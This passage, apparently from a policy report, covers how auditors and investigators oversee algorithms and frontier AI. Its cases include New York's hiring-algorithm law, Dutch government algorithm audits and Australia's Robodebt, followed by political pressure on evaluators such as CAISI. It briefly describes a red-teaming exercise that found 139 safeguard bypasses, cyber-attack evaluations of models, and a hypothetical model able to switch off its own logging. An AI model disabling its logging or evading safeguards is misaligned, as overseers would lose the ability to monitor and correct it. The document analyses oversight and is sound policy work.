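Wright and colleagues thought the law gave the department no power to investigate proactively, while the Comptroller concluded that the department could do so but rarely did. The Comptroller seems to be right, because the law lets the city's lawyers bring any appropriate case to correct a violation and does not mention complaints. However, the law does not include a specific right to inspect an employer's software. Such a right would make unprompted checks much easier.

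The department agreed to carry out 10 of the audit's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer complaint instructions, better training, more technical help and more thorough reviews of bias audits. It refused to study why so few people complain or to set up a process for finding violations without complaints, and it did not commit to investigating all 17 potential violations the auditors had found. It cited limited resources and said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, though it had no good way to look for such evidence and had rejected the recommendations that would have given it one.

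The department has changed a great deal since then, mainly because the city elected a new mayor. Its new commissioner, Sam Levine, used to run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. In September 2026 he announced a research division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This In New York City* (2026), and the mayor plans to add 71 posts to a staff of 450. Legal 500's *New York City Broadens Its Consumer Protection And Antitrust Enforcement Agenda* (2026) reports that in October the department and two other city agencies warned that companies can't avoid responsibility by blaming an algorithm. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) requires a published study of how hiring algorithms affect employees. Levine's biggest case so far, a $131.5 million settlement with DoorDash, is about delivery workers' pay. It is not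 yet clear whether he will use the new staff to enforce Local Law 144.

Connecticut's new law, which takes effect in October 2027, borrows from New York's Local Law 144 but requires employers to notify applicants instead of commissioning bias audits, according to Cunningham and Witt (2026) in *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*. The notice must give the tool's name and purpose, the kind of decision it informs, which personal data it will analyse and how, where the data come from, and the employer's contact details. This avoids the cost of weak audits, but the notice does not have to include any bias test results.

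### The Netherlands Court of Audit

The Netherlands Court of Audit prepared for several years before it judged any agency's algorithm. In *Why are we auditing algorithms?* (2020), it announced its first audit of the subject, which aimed to learn which algorithms the government used, what effects they had and how to assess them. The government had no common set of basic requirements for algorithms, so the court consulted the agencies and wrote one. *Understanding algorithms* (2021) sets out the resulting framework, which covers governance, the model and its data, privacy, IT security and ethics. The court also put the framework online, so agencies could see in advance what auditors would ask.

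The 2021 report found that the government designed its algorithms around its own interests and paid too little attention to citizens, who need to understand how an algorithm affects them and where they can object. The court also rejected the idea that algorithms have to be black boxes.

In 2022 the Netherlands Court of Audit applied the framework to nine algorithms, both simple and complex, used by different agencies. Some only supported staff, for example by matching number plates to addresses so that traffic fines reach the right person, while others partly automated decisions on matters such as housing benefit. Three passed and six failed, according to the court's *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022). The failures exposed the government to risks such as bias, data leaks and poor control over how an algorithm performed. Nine hand-picked algorithms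 can't show how common such failures are across the government, but a two-thirds failure rate was a good reason to look further.

The court recognised that switching off an algorithm can also carry risks. The Social Insurance Bank, which pays state pensions and some other benefits, had stopped using an algorithm to assess applications for personal care budgets. The court warned that staff then had to do more by hand and received fewer alerts about possible misuse.

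In October 2024 the court published a broader review. It asked 70 government organisations about their AI systems, and they reported 433, according to DataGuidance's *Netherlands*. Of these, 120 were in regular use and 167 were experiments. The organisations had not properly assessed the risks of about half the systems, and only 5% appeared in the government's public register of algorithms, according to Dutch News' *Government use of AI unregulated and open to risk* (2024).

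Most organisations used three systems or fewer, but the police had 23 and the benefits agency UWV had ten. The court could not rule out that some systems would be illegal under the EU's AI Act. The court's Ewout Irrgang told the NL Times that you can only control the risks when you know them.

The court checked only a few systems in its 2022 review, but it checked them closely. Its 2024 review covered much more of the government and relied on what the organisations reported. An organisation that has lost track of its algorithms, or doesn't think of them as AI, will report too few, so the count of 433 is best read as a minimum.

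It is hard to tell how much the audits changed. A 5% registration rate suggests that many agencies had not taken the transparency advice seriously. The police's Crime Anticipation System, which predicts where crimes are likely, failed the 2022 audit. The NL Times reported in February 2026 that it was to be discontinued, but after nearly four years the audit may have had little to do with that decision. *Probation service used error-ridden algorithms to assess risks* (Dutch News, 2026) reports that justice ministry inspectors found the same month that the probation service had been using faulty algorithms to assess whether offenders were likely to commit more crimes. Five years after the court published its framework, inspectors were still finding serious errors in a system that affects people's liberty.

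### Robodebt

The own-initiative investigation into Australia's Robodebt scheme is the clearest case of such an investigation doing harm. In July 2016, the Department of Human Services, which paid most welfare benefits, launched an automated system that looked for overpayments by comparing the income people had declared with tax records. Officials had investigated about 20,000 discrepancies a year manually, and the department expected the new system to handle about 783,000 in its first year.

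Benefits depended on income in each fortnight, but tax records often showed only a total for a longer period. If a person did not supply the details, the system spread the total evenly over the fortnights. Suppose a casual worker has one job all year, but earns $1,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights and nothing for the other 13. The worker claims a benefit only for the fortnights without work. The system spreads the $13,000 over 26 fortnights and assumes an income of $500 in each. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100, the system calculates an overpayment of

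0.5 × ($500 − $100) × 13 = $2,600

even though the worker owes nothing.

The scheme was notorious by the end of 2016. The Commonwealth Ombudsman received 241 complaints about the debts between November 2016 and January 2017, and opened an own-motion investigation that January. The complaints prompted the investigation, but the own-motion power let the office examine the whole system instead of settling each complaint separately.

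The acting Ombudsman, Richard Glenn, published the report, *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* (Glenn, 2017), within about three months. He drew on complaints, internal documents, several briefings and a visit to the department. He criticised the rushed launch, poor staff training and unclear letters that left out the compliance team's phone number. After his office raised concerns, the department stopped automatically charging a 10% recovery fee to people who responded to it.

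Glenn was wrong on the most important question. The report stated that the debts were accurate, "based on the information which is available to DHS at the time". The department (DHS) had itself caused the gaps in that information. It used to demand pay records from employers, but the new scheme left people to find their own, sometimes from several years earlier. The report described this change and acknowledged that averaging overstated some debts, but it did not address whether the department could lawfully claim a debt based on an average alone.

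Others saw the problem at the time. On the day the report came out, Senator Rachel Siewert called it "carefully worded" and objected that the department was still averaging the income of people whose earnings varied, according to the Australian Greens' *Ombudsman report shows huge flaws remain with automated debt recovery system* (2017). A month earlier, Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that hears welfare appeals, had ruled that averaged income did not prove a debt. The tribunal did not publish first-level welfare decisions, and the department did not appeal to the higher level, where decisions were published. A duty to publish those rulings would have alerted thousands of people with similar debts, and their lawyers.

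In April 2019 the Ombudsman reported "significant progress" on all eight of its 2017 recommendations, which the department had accepted (Commonwealth Ombudsman, 2019). None of them dealt with whether the debts were lawful, so the follow-up didn't either. In November the government conceded in court that a debt based on averaging was unlawful. A federal judge later put the total wrongly claimed at more than $1.7 billion, from about 433,000 people.

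A royal commission under Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, examined the affair and reported in July 2023. The Department of Social Services, responsible for welfare policy, had received internal legal advice in 2014 that averaging did not comply with the law. The commission found that officials in both departments had acted to mislead and impede the Ombudsman's investigation when the scheme's legality came into question.

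It also found that the Department of Human Services had influenced the Ombudsman's report. The Ombudsman's office showed the department drafts, as fairness required, and then adopted much of the wording the department proposed. Ministers and officials later cited the published report as evidence that the scheme was sound, so publishing it probably prolonged Robodebt.

The commission recommended a legal duty for department heads and officials to help the Ombudsman with investigations. It also wanted the Ombudsman to log communications with a department during an own-motion case, so that a later reviewer could see who had suggested a sentence and when.

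### Why the investigations turned out so differently

All three bodies had legal access to the agencies they examined, and the Ombudsman's team had plenty. But the team learned most of what it knew about the legal basis for Robodebt from the departments, whose officials had a reason to hide the doubts. The Comptroller's auditors got their best results from their own phone calls and from audit summaries that anyone could read online, neither of which the city could control. An investigator who depends on the audited body for documents should look for at least one source that the body doesn't handle. For Robodebt, that could have been the tribunal's rulings, or pay slips from a few hundred people with debts, which the Ombudsman's office could have compared with the system's figures.

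These investigations often depended more on careful legal reading than on technical skill. The Comptroller's auditors mostly needed to read the law's requirements carefully and check each company against them. The city department had access to technologists but did not use them. In the Robodebt case, the Ombudsman's staff understood the data matching well enough to describe it accurately, but they needed a lawyer who would read the welfare law independently instead of taking the departments' word for it. The Dutch court's work was more technical, and the court spent two years building the expertise and the framework before it gave any agency a failing grade.

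The Comptroller's auditors repeated the city's work rather than accept its result. This is a much better test than asking an agency how it reached a conclusion, and it took little work here because the sample was only 32 companies. The Ombudsman's office treated the purpose of the debt scheme as settled government policy, as an ombudsman normally should, but it also seems to have treated the scheme's legality as settled.

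Follow-up only helps if the investigators asked the right questions in the first report. The Ombudsman checked diligently that the department had improved its letters. In New York, the Comptroller identified the main weakness, but the city refused the most relevant recommendations and nobody could force it to accept them. DiNapoli's office does follow up, and in August 2026 it found that the city had only partly carried out recommendations from a 2023 audit of the city's use of AI, according to City & State (2026).

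### How much of this applies to frontier developers

Some of New York's problems would be smaller for frontier AI. An employer can argue that its tool is too unimportant for Local Law 144 to cover, but the Illinois act on frontier models identifies companies by training computation and revenue, which are harder to dispute. Employers also usually rent their software, so they and their auditors can't easily examine the model or its training data, whereas a frontier developer has both.

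An impact ratio has a formula, yet the city found 1 problem and the state found 17 at the same companies. There is no comparable formula for the risk that a model escapes human control. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) uses Local Law 144 to show how much a law can leave to the auditor, including how to get access to an algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Competent auditors would disagree even more if lawmakers left the same questions open for frontier models.

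New York's complaint figures apply almost directly here. If employers used these tools on a million applicants in two years, two complaints would mean that 0.0002% of the people affected complained, a fiftieth of the rate in the earlier comparison of complaints with random inspections. For an unreleased model, the rate would be zero.

The biggest difference is access, since audit offices and ombudsmen mostly have no powers outside government. If a ministry bought Larkspur's coding model, an audit office could examine the contract, the ministry's own tests and any incidents on its computers, but not the nine hours, which happened inside the company. The Lima Declaration offers one way to extend this access, because it calls for audit offices to have the power to audit how institutions use public subsidies, and to examine an institution's entire finances if the subsidy is large enough. A government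 that gives a developer land, electricity or computing power could make an audit of the developer's safety practices a condition of the deal.

Robodebt is the most relevant of the three cases, even though its algorithm was only a crude averaging rule, because the failure was in the relationship between an investigator and the body it was investigating. AI evaluators are in a similar position. They also rely on documents and briefings from the organisation they are judging, and they edit drafts after it comments, as METR and Redwood's researchers did with their Hugging Face report. There is no evidence that OpenAI misled them as the Australian departments misled the Ombudsman. But if a developer did mislead an evaluator, the evaluator might publish an accurate account of the wrong question, as Glenn did. Evaluators can adopt the royal commission's idea of a communications log without any new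 law, and could publish the log with the report once the developer has removed any trade secrets.

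## How political pressure limits investigation and publication

A subject is politically sensitive when investigating it could hurt people with power over the investigator, or others whom those in power want to please, such as party allies, large companies or a foreign government during trade talks. The officials who misled Australia's Ombudsman over Robodebt, for example, were defending a policy that their ministers had championed rather than a trade secret.

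National-security secrecy is meant to keep information from people who could use it to do harm, but outsiders often can't tell it apart from secrecy that protects officials from embarrassment. Suppose a defence ministry buys Larkspur's coding model and an inspector finds that the model can switch off its own logging. Officials have good reason to keep the exact command secret. But disclosing that the minister signed the contract after staff had warned against it would embarrass the minister without helping an attacker. If officials classify the whole report, they hide both.

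When officials cite security as the reason for withholding a report, it helps to ask whether a hostile state or a criminal would gain from the sensitive passage, whether a new government that the passage did not embarrass would still hide it, and whether officials could remove it and publish the rest. If they could publish the rest but publish nothing, security is probably not the whole reason.

Political pressure can affect what a body investigates, whether and when it publishes, how it words its findings, and whether it keeps its budget and leaders. The pressure can be subtler than a minister's order, and staff who expect trouble may hold back before anyone asks them to.

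### A finished report that never appeared

In October 2024 about 40 researchers spent two days at a security conference in Virginia attacking AI systems to find their weaknesses, an exercise known as red teaming. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a research agency in the US Commerce Department, ran it with the AI safety company Humane Intelligence. The targets included Meta's Llama model and an avatar generator made by Synthesia. The testers found 139 new ways around the systems' safeguards, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, which summarises an investigation by the magazine *WIRED*. Llama, for example, shared information about joining terrorist groups when asked in Russian, Marathi, Telugu or Gujarati. Some categories in NIST's risk framework reportedly proved too vague to use.

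The participants wrote a report, but NIST did not publish it. One of them confirmed this in a short post on a Williams College website, *unofficial publication* (2025). The post noted that it was January 2025 and said readers could draw their own conclusions.

The reason for withholding the report is uncertain. Several people familiar with the matter told *WIRED* that it stayed private to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration. One participant suspected that the reason was hostility to work on diversity. Another theory is that the government had become more interested in weapons of mass destruction. The Commerce Department and NIST declined to comment. A former NIST employee said that releasing similar studies had already been "very difficult" under President Biden.

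Security concerns can explain only part of the decision not to publish. Some of the 139 methods would have helped attackers, but NIST could have published the number, the types of weakness and the complaints about its framework. It did publish another report from the same programme, *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* by Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, which covers a pilot evaluation of seven applications from five organisations. If *WIRED*'s sources are right, people at NIST guessed what the new administration would dislike, so it didn't have to order them to withhold the report.

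In July 2025 the administration's AI Action Plan called for much the same kind of red teaming, and for NIST to remove terms such as "misinformation" and "climate change" from its risk framework. Such a change can affect more audits than blocking a single report, because auditors who use the revised framework have less reason to look at those subjects.

### Which companies' models the US government reports on

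NIST also houses the main federal body that tests frontier models. The Biden administration created it as the AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and recently renamed it again as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It gets early access to American models through voluntary agreements. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that were still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. It has published very few of these evaluations.

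| Developer | How CAISI gets access | Published evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Voluntary agreement | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 2024 |
| OpenAI | Voluntary agreement | o1, 2024 |
| Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI | Voluntary agreements announced in May 2026 | None found |
| DeepSeek (China) | Anyone can download the models | Several models, 2025; V4 Pro, 2026 |
| Moonshot AI (China) | Tested shortly before the weights were due for release | Kimi K3, 2026 |

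NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* and the o1 report by US AISI and UK AISI (2024) were joint projects with Britain's AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute. NIST's list of the centre's publications up to June 2026 includes no later evaluation devoted to an American model.

This pattern could have innocent explanations. CAISI doesn't need DeepSeek's cooperation to test its models, but American developers often give CAISI versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed, and they might stop if the results became public. The AI Action Plan also asked for evaluations of Chinese models. But the 2024 reports show that CAISI's predecessor could publish findings about American models that it tested under voluntary agreements.

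The choice of subject also affects how findings sound. According to NIST, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "American AI dominates" when CAISI released its 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek. The evaluation did find that DeepSeek's models lagged behind American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports that in 2026 CAISI judged DeepSeek's V4 Pro the most capable Chinese model it had tested and put it about eight months behind the leading American models.

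A lead in AI capability isn't always reassuring. In NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), testers had models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. Kimi K3 completed 17 steps on average, and the best American models completed 28.5. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks, while the American models had their safeguards switched off for the test, so the figures do not show which public product is riskier. The most capable attackers in the study were American, but that result appears only as a comparison in a report about a Chinese model.

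CAISI also seems to have dropped a subject that the administration had chosen. The AI Action Plan directed CAISI to examine whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party talking points, and CAISI's 2025 DeepSeek evaluation covered censorship. In a letter to Lutnick, Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, cited reports that CAISI had stopped publishing such findings in its latest evaluations, and asked whether it would test for talking points and censorship in future. The Kimi K3 assessment was explicitly a preliminary study of hacking ability, which may explain why it left them out.

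### The pause in June 2026

In June 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while the government carried out a new executive order. Gizmodo's summary of the story, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, names National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as one of the officials who gave the instruction. The *Journal*'s unnamed sources linked the instruction to fears that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. A White House spokeswoman replied that carrying out the president's AI agenda was "a whole-of-government effort", but did not address the pause.

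The executive order gives some support to the security explanation because it requires the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency to create a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities. The NSA's director decides when to share the results with developers and researchers. *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026) describes these provisions. Budd, a Republican, accepts the need to protect critical systems but wants CAISI to publish as much of its research as possible because other researchers build on it.

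A complete pause goes further than security requires. The Kimi K3 assessment came out in July, after the reported instruction, and gave scores and success rates without explaining how to attack anything. The British institute has continued to publish similar results for American models. On 1 December it announced that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had solved the institute's hardest simulated network attack in just over five hours, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*. An equally detailed one-page American summary would add little danger.

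The *Journal*'s story suggests that the pause came from a dispute over which part of the government should control testing. Some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. Such a dispute can keep findings private even if nobody objects to their content. There is no good evidence that officials paused the reports to protect companies, and OpenAI had just called for the government to strengthen CAISI.

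The pause also changed less than the headlines suggested, since CAISI had apparently published no evaluation of an American model for about 18 months. On 24 November the centre still asked for comments on NIST's draft *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), which gives guidance on measuring how much AI helps people carry out tasks. Guidance on methods is useful to other testers, but the public can't learn from it what CAISI found in its own tests.

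Outsiders know even less about the rules for the new testing programme. The administration finished its voluntary framework for evaluating frontier models in August, but an official gave no details, according to WCBI's *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. After the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the records, the government handed over 132 pages. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) describes the disclosure as very partial.

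### Jobs and budgets

CAISI has lost two directors since April 2026. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, lost the job that month after four days. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* cites a *Washington Post* report that White House officials were concerned about his ties to Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration. A director's past work at a company the agency will test is a reasonable concern, but Burns had given up his Anthropic shares. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months without a public explanation, as Collins (2026) reports in *Trump’s head of AI safety agency just resigned*. Khanna's letter cites reports that the White House ousted both men, but the evidence is much stronger for Burns.

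In May the Commerce Department announced CAISI's agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, then removed the announcement from its website within a week. Reuters could not establish why, and the department did not immediately reply (*Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*).

In November two former officials said the White House had asked CAISI's staff to report informally to one of its offices. They spoke anonymously to protect current staff, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*. Critics fear the centre might alter or mute its findings to please the technology industry. Others think working closer to the president could bring it more influence and perhaps more money. The White House did not answer specific questions about the arrangement.

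A small budget can also limit what a body finds. Congress gives CAISI $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. A loan raises the total to about $15 million this year, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Transformer also notes that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic published with three recent models list several vulnerabilities that the British institute found and none that CAISI found. CAISI may have found some that the companies did not mention. But even without orders to avoid a subject, a body with so few staff has to leave many subjects uninvestigated.

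The clearest threats to auditors' jobs involved inspectors general, who audit US government departments from the inside and report to both Congress and the department's head. The law requires the president to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons before dismissing one, but this gave them very little protection. In January 2025, four days after taking office, President Trump dismissed about 17 of them without proper notice. The dismissal emails gave only "changing priorities" as the reason. In September 2025 a federal judge ruled the dismissals unlawful but refused to reinstate the inspectors who had sued, because the president could give proper notice and dismiss them again.

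Paul Martin, the inspector general of the foreign aid agency USAID, kept his job in that round. He was fired in February 2025, a day after his office warned that a funding freeze and staff cuts had weakened its oversight of $8.2 billion in humanitarian aid. The dismissal email gave no reason. The timing suggests retaliation but doesn't prove it, and other inspectors will have noticed it either way.

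The heads of independent agencies have since lost much of their legal protection against dismissal. On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court held 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* that Congress may not restrict the president's power to dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission. The Court reasoned that an agency exercises executive power when it carries out Congress's instructions "against private parties", and that the president must be able to dismiss the people who exercise that power. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the president can now probably dismiss members of dozens of similar bodies at will.

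In a separate case the same day, the Court upheld the protection of the Federal Reserve's governors because of its "distinct historical tradition". A new AI regulator would have no such tradition, so a president could probably dismiss its leaders if they issued rules for developers or sued them. A body that only investigated and published would have a better argument for protected terms. But the Court declined to define the limits of executive power, and nobody has tested that argument since the ruling.

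### American pressure on EU enforcement

In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs and restrictions on chip exports against countries whose digital rules, in his view, discriminated against American technology companies. A week later the European Commission postponed a planned fine on Google over its advertising business, reportedly after the EU trade commissioner raised concerns. The Commission imposed the €2.95 billion fine on 5 September. In December it fined X €120 million under the Digital Services Act. Later that month the US State Department barred four campaigners and Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had championed the act, from entering the country. The department accused them of pressing American platforms to censor Americans, and the Commission condemned the bans.

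These events are good evidence that trade politics can affect the timing of a decision. They don't show that the Commission dropped a case or reduced a fine, but outsiders would find either very hard to detect.

The AI Office is more exposed to political pressure than a separate agency would be, because it is part of the Commission. The commissioners who would approve a fine on an American AI developer also negotiate with Washington over tariffs. EU treaties forbid commissioners to take instructions from any government, and the AI Act tells national authorities to exercise their powers independently and impartially. Neither rule protects the AI Office from the Commission's own interest in a trade deal. But a small agency might find American threats harder to resist than the Commission, which represents a large market and can threaten tariffs of its own. The Commission's reported plan to open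 proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic suggests the pressure has not stopped it from acting. A dated record of each decision to open or drop a case would let a parliamentary committee check whether trade talks had affected the decision.

### Federal pressure on state laws

Executive Order 14365, which Trump signed in December 2025, pressures states that write AI laws. It directs the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court and the Commerce Department to identify the ones it considers onerous. States whose laws are identified as onerous could lose some federal broadband funding. The order singles out laws that might unconstitutionally force developers to disclose information, and these could include laws that impose a publication duty.

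The administration argues that complying with 50 different sets of rules would hold back American companies. This is an ordinary policy argument, and Congress could settle it openly by passing a federal law. Withholding broadband money, by contrast, punishes states for laws that no court has struck down.

An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself, and the threat to withhold broadband money did not stop the most relevant state laws. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act later that month, and Illinois passed its audit law the following year. Poorer states that need the money more might be more cautious. If a state gives up a planned publication duty, the public loses every report the law would have produced, without any official having to suppress one.

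### Investigations opened for partisan ends

Officials who can open an investigation without a complaint can use that power to punish opponents, because responding takes time and money even if the target has done nothing wrong.

In May 2025 the Federal Trade Commission demanded records from Media Matters, a left-leaning group that had reported on advertisements beside extremist posts on X. The agency said it was examining possible collusion to organise advertising boycotts. In August a federal judge temporarily blocked the demand, finding that it was probably retaliation for the group's journalism. An agency can use the same kind of power to question AI developers, and after *Slaughter* its commissioners have more reason to consider what the president wants.

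Legislators are openly partisan, so their investigations carry this risk from the start. In March 2025 Jim Jordan, the Republican chairman of the House Judiciary Committee, asked 16 technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for their communications with the Biden administration. He wanted to know whether the administration had pressed them to censor AI systems.

Democrats will have the power to issue subpoenas when they take control of both houses of Congress on 3 January 2027. After their election victory, Senator Ed Markey joked that they would need "to plant new forests for all of the subpoenas we’ll be printing", according to Lau and colleagues. Democrats and outside groups have indicated that their oversight will cover how AI companies disclose safety incidents. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) collects the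 announcements in lawmakers' own words.

Many of these concern Nvidia, whose chips most AI developers depend on. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November in a counter-intelligence scandal, and the board reinstated him 11 days later after Trump lobbied its members. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become Speaker of the House, promised an investigation into "business malfeasance by NVIDIA and corrupt abuse of power" by Lutnick and the Commerce Department. His wording presumed wrongdoing before Democrats had the power to investigate. Senator John Curtis, a Republican, asked who in the government had weighed in, what they had told the board, and why the board had concluded that there was no risk. An investigation of those questions could still find Lutnick innocent.

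Ambition can influence whom lawmakers choose to scrutinize as much as party loyalty does. Representative Delia Ramirez was seeking to chair the subcommittee that oversees the Department of Homeland Security when she led a letter demanding answers from 12 of the department's technology contractors. Representative Greg Casar and 36 other House Democrats asked the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission to investigate Google over a plan to cut off its search engine in schools that disable AI for students. Whatever their motives, the lawmakers may have good grounds in both cases.

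Partisan investigators can also be the only people willing to investigate. An administration has little reason to examine its own part in Huang's return. Khanna could ask Lutnick why CAISI had stopped publishing, but couldn't make him answer because he was a member of the minority. Some Republicans have joined the criticism over Nvidia, which makes those inquiries harder to dismiss.

A committee does damage when it is selective with evidence. If the new majority obtained METR's unredacted 100-page report on Anthropic and released only the four most alarming paragraphs, the public would see accurate findings without METR's doubts about them, and other developers would probably show evaluators less. A committee can reduce this risk by asking all the leading developers the same questions, giving both parties the same documents and publishing complete transcripts. Control over interviews is already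 in dispute. In late November, Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, complained that its Republican chairman had excluded the committee from interviews with Huang and Nvidia's general counsel.

### How well the usual safeguards work

A fixed term protects an auditor only if nobody can end it early. In the United States, the best remaining example is probably the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit office. Its head serves for 15 years, and the president cannot dismiss them. But the Supreme Court held in 1986 that an officer whom Congress can remove may not execute the laws, so the office can examine and report but cannot order a developer to change anything. The protection may be worth that limit when the aim is to publish findings.

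Separate funding stops a hostile majority from cutting an auditor's money in the yearly budget, but someone still has to approve that money. Companies fund the PCAOB, for example, but the SEC still cut its budget. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes an independent body to accredit and fund AI evaluators, which could make them less dependent on developers. A bill in Congress would write CAISI's role into law and raise its funding to $20 million, according to Transformer. The law would make the centre harder to abolish, though a president could probably still replace its director.

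Reporting to the legislature works best when some legislators want to read the reports. If only a committee chair from the governing party receives them, the chair may not share them. The law should therefore require that the senior members of both parties receive them at the same time. Budd and Khanna both wanted CAISI to publish, so reports sent directly to Congress might have found readers in both parties. But CAISI has no obligation to send Congress its model evaluations, and it can easily ignore letters from individual members.

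Published selection criteria protect against both suppression and partisan targeting. CAISI could commit to testing every model trained with more than a certain amount of computation within 60 days of release. It would then have to explain why it had skipped a company close to the White House or tested a White House critic twice. Vague criteria such as "significant public concern" would not help much. CAISI would also need some freedom to depart from its criteria, because nobody can predict every danger.

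The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could require a supermajority vote before a commission acts. On a board with three members from the president's party and two from the other, a four-vote rule would stop the majority from opening a partisan case alone. It would also let the two minority members protect a company they favoured. Since *Slaughter*, the president could dismiss both of them, leaving the board with too few members to act.

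Rules about an agency's procedures are less legally vulnerable than rules about dismissing its head. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Supreme Court has never questioned Congress's power to set generally applicable procedures for agencies. A president may be able to dismiss the head of an AI regulator at will, but a deadline for publishing its reports would still bind the successor.

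### Does automatic publication protect auditors?

An auditor who must publish by a set date can tell an angry minister that the law requires it. The minister would then have to ask the auditor to break the law, which is riskier than asking for a delay. A deadline also keeps auditors from holding back a report out of their own caution. If NIST had been required to publish within 60 days of the red-teaming exercise, its report would have come out by the end of December 2024, before the change of government.

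Politicians who can't block a finished report will probably try to discourage the investigation or influence the draft instead, as the Australian departments did with the Ombudsman's report on Robodebt. But they have less information to act on at these earlier stages, because nobody yet knows what the investigation will find.

Say that an audit body runs ten investigations a year, and two of them would embarrass the minister. If the minister can read the finished reports and block any of them, neither embarrassing report appears. If publication is automatic, the minister can only cancel investigations in advance. Cancelling two at random removes, on average,

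2 × 2/10 = 0.4

embarrassing reports, so 1.6 still come out. To be certain of stopping both, the minister would have to cancel all ten, which people would notice.

The protection is weaker when the minister can guess which investigations would be politically damaging. This is often easy in frontier AI, because there are few developers and their political ties are well known. If the law required the body to examine every large developer, the minister could cancel fewer investigations.

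Influence on drafts is harder to prevent. If the publication deadline is counted from the day the report is finished, officials can avoid publishing by never finishing it. The deadline should instead be counted from an event they can't postpone, such as the last day of testing or the model's public release. The communications log that the Robodebt royal commission proposed would also help, as would a public list of open investigations. An official outside the agency's chain of command could approve redactions of genuine security secrets.

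A publication deadline doesn't help if the body stops testing. The AI Action Plan directed CAISI to examine Chinese models for censorship and to publish the results "as appropriate", which let officials decide whether to publish. A law could instead require the test every year and set a deadline for publishing the results.
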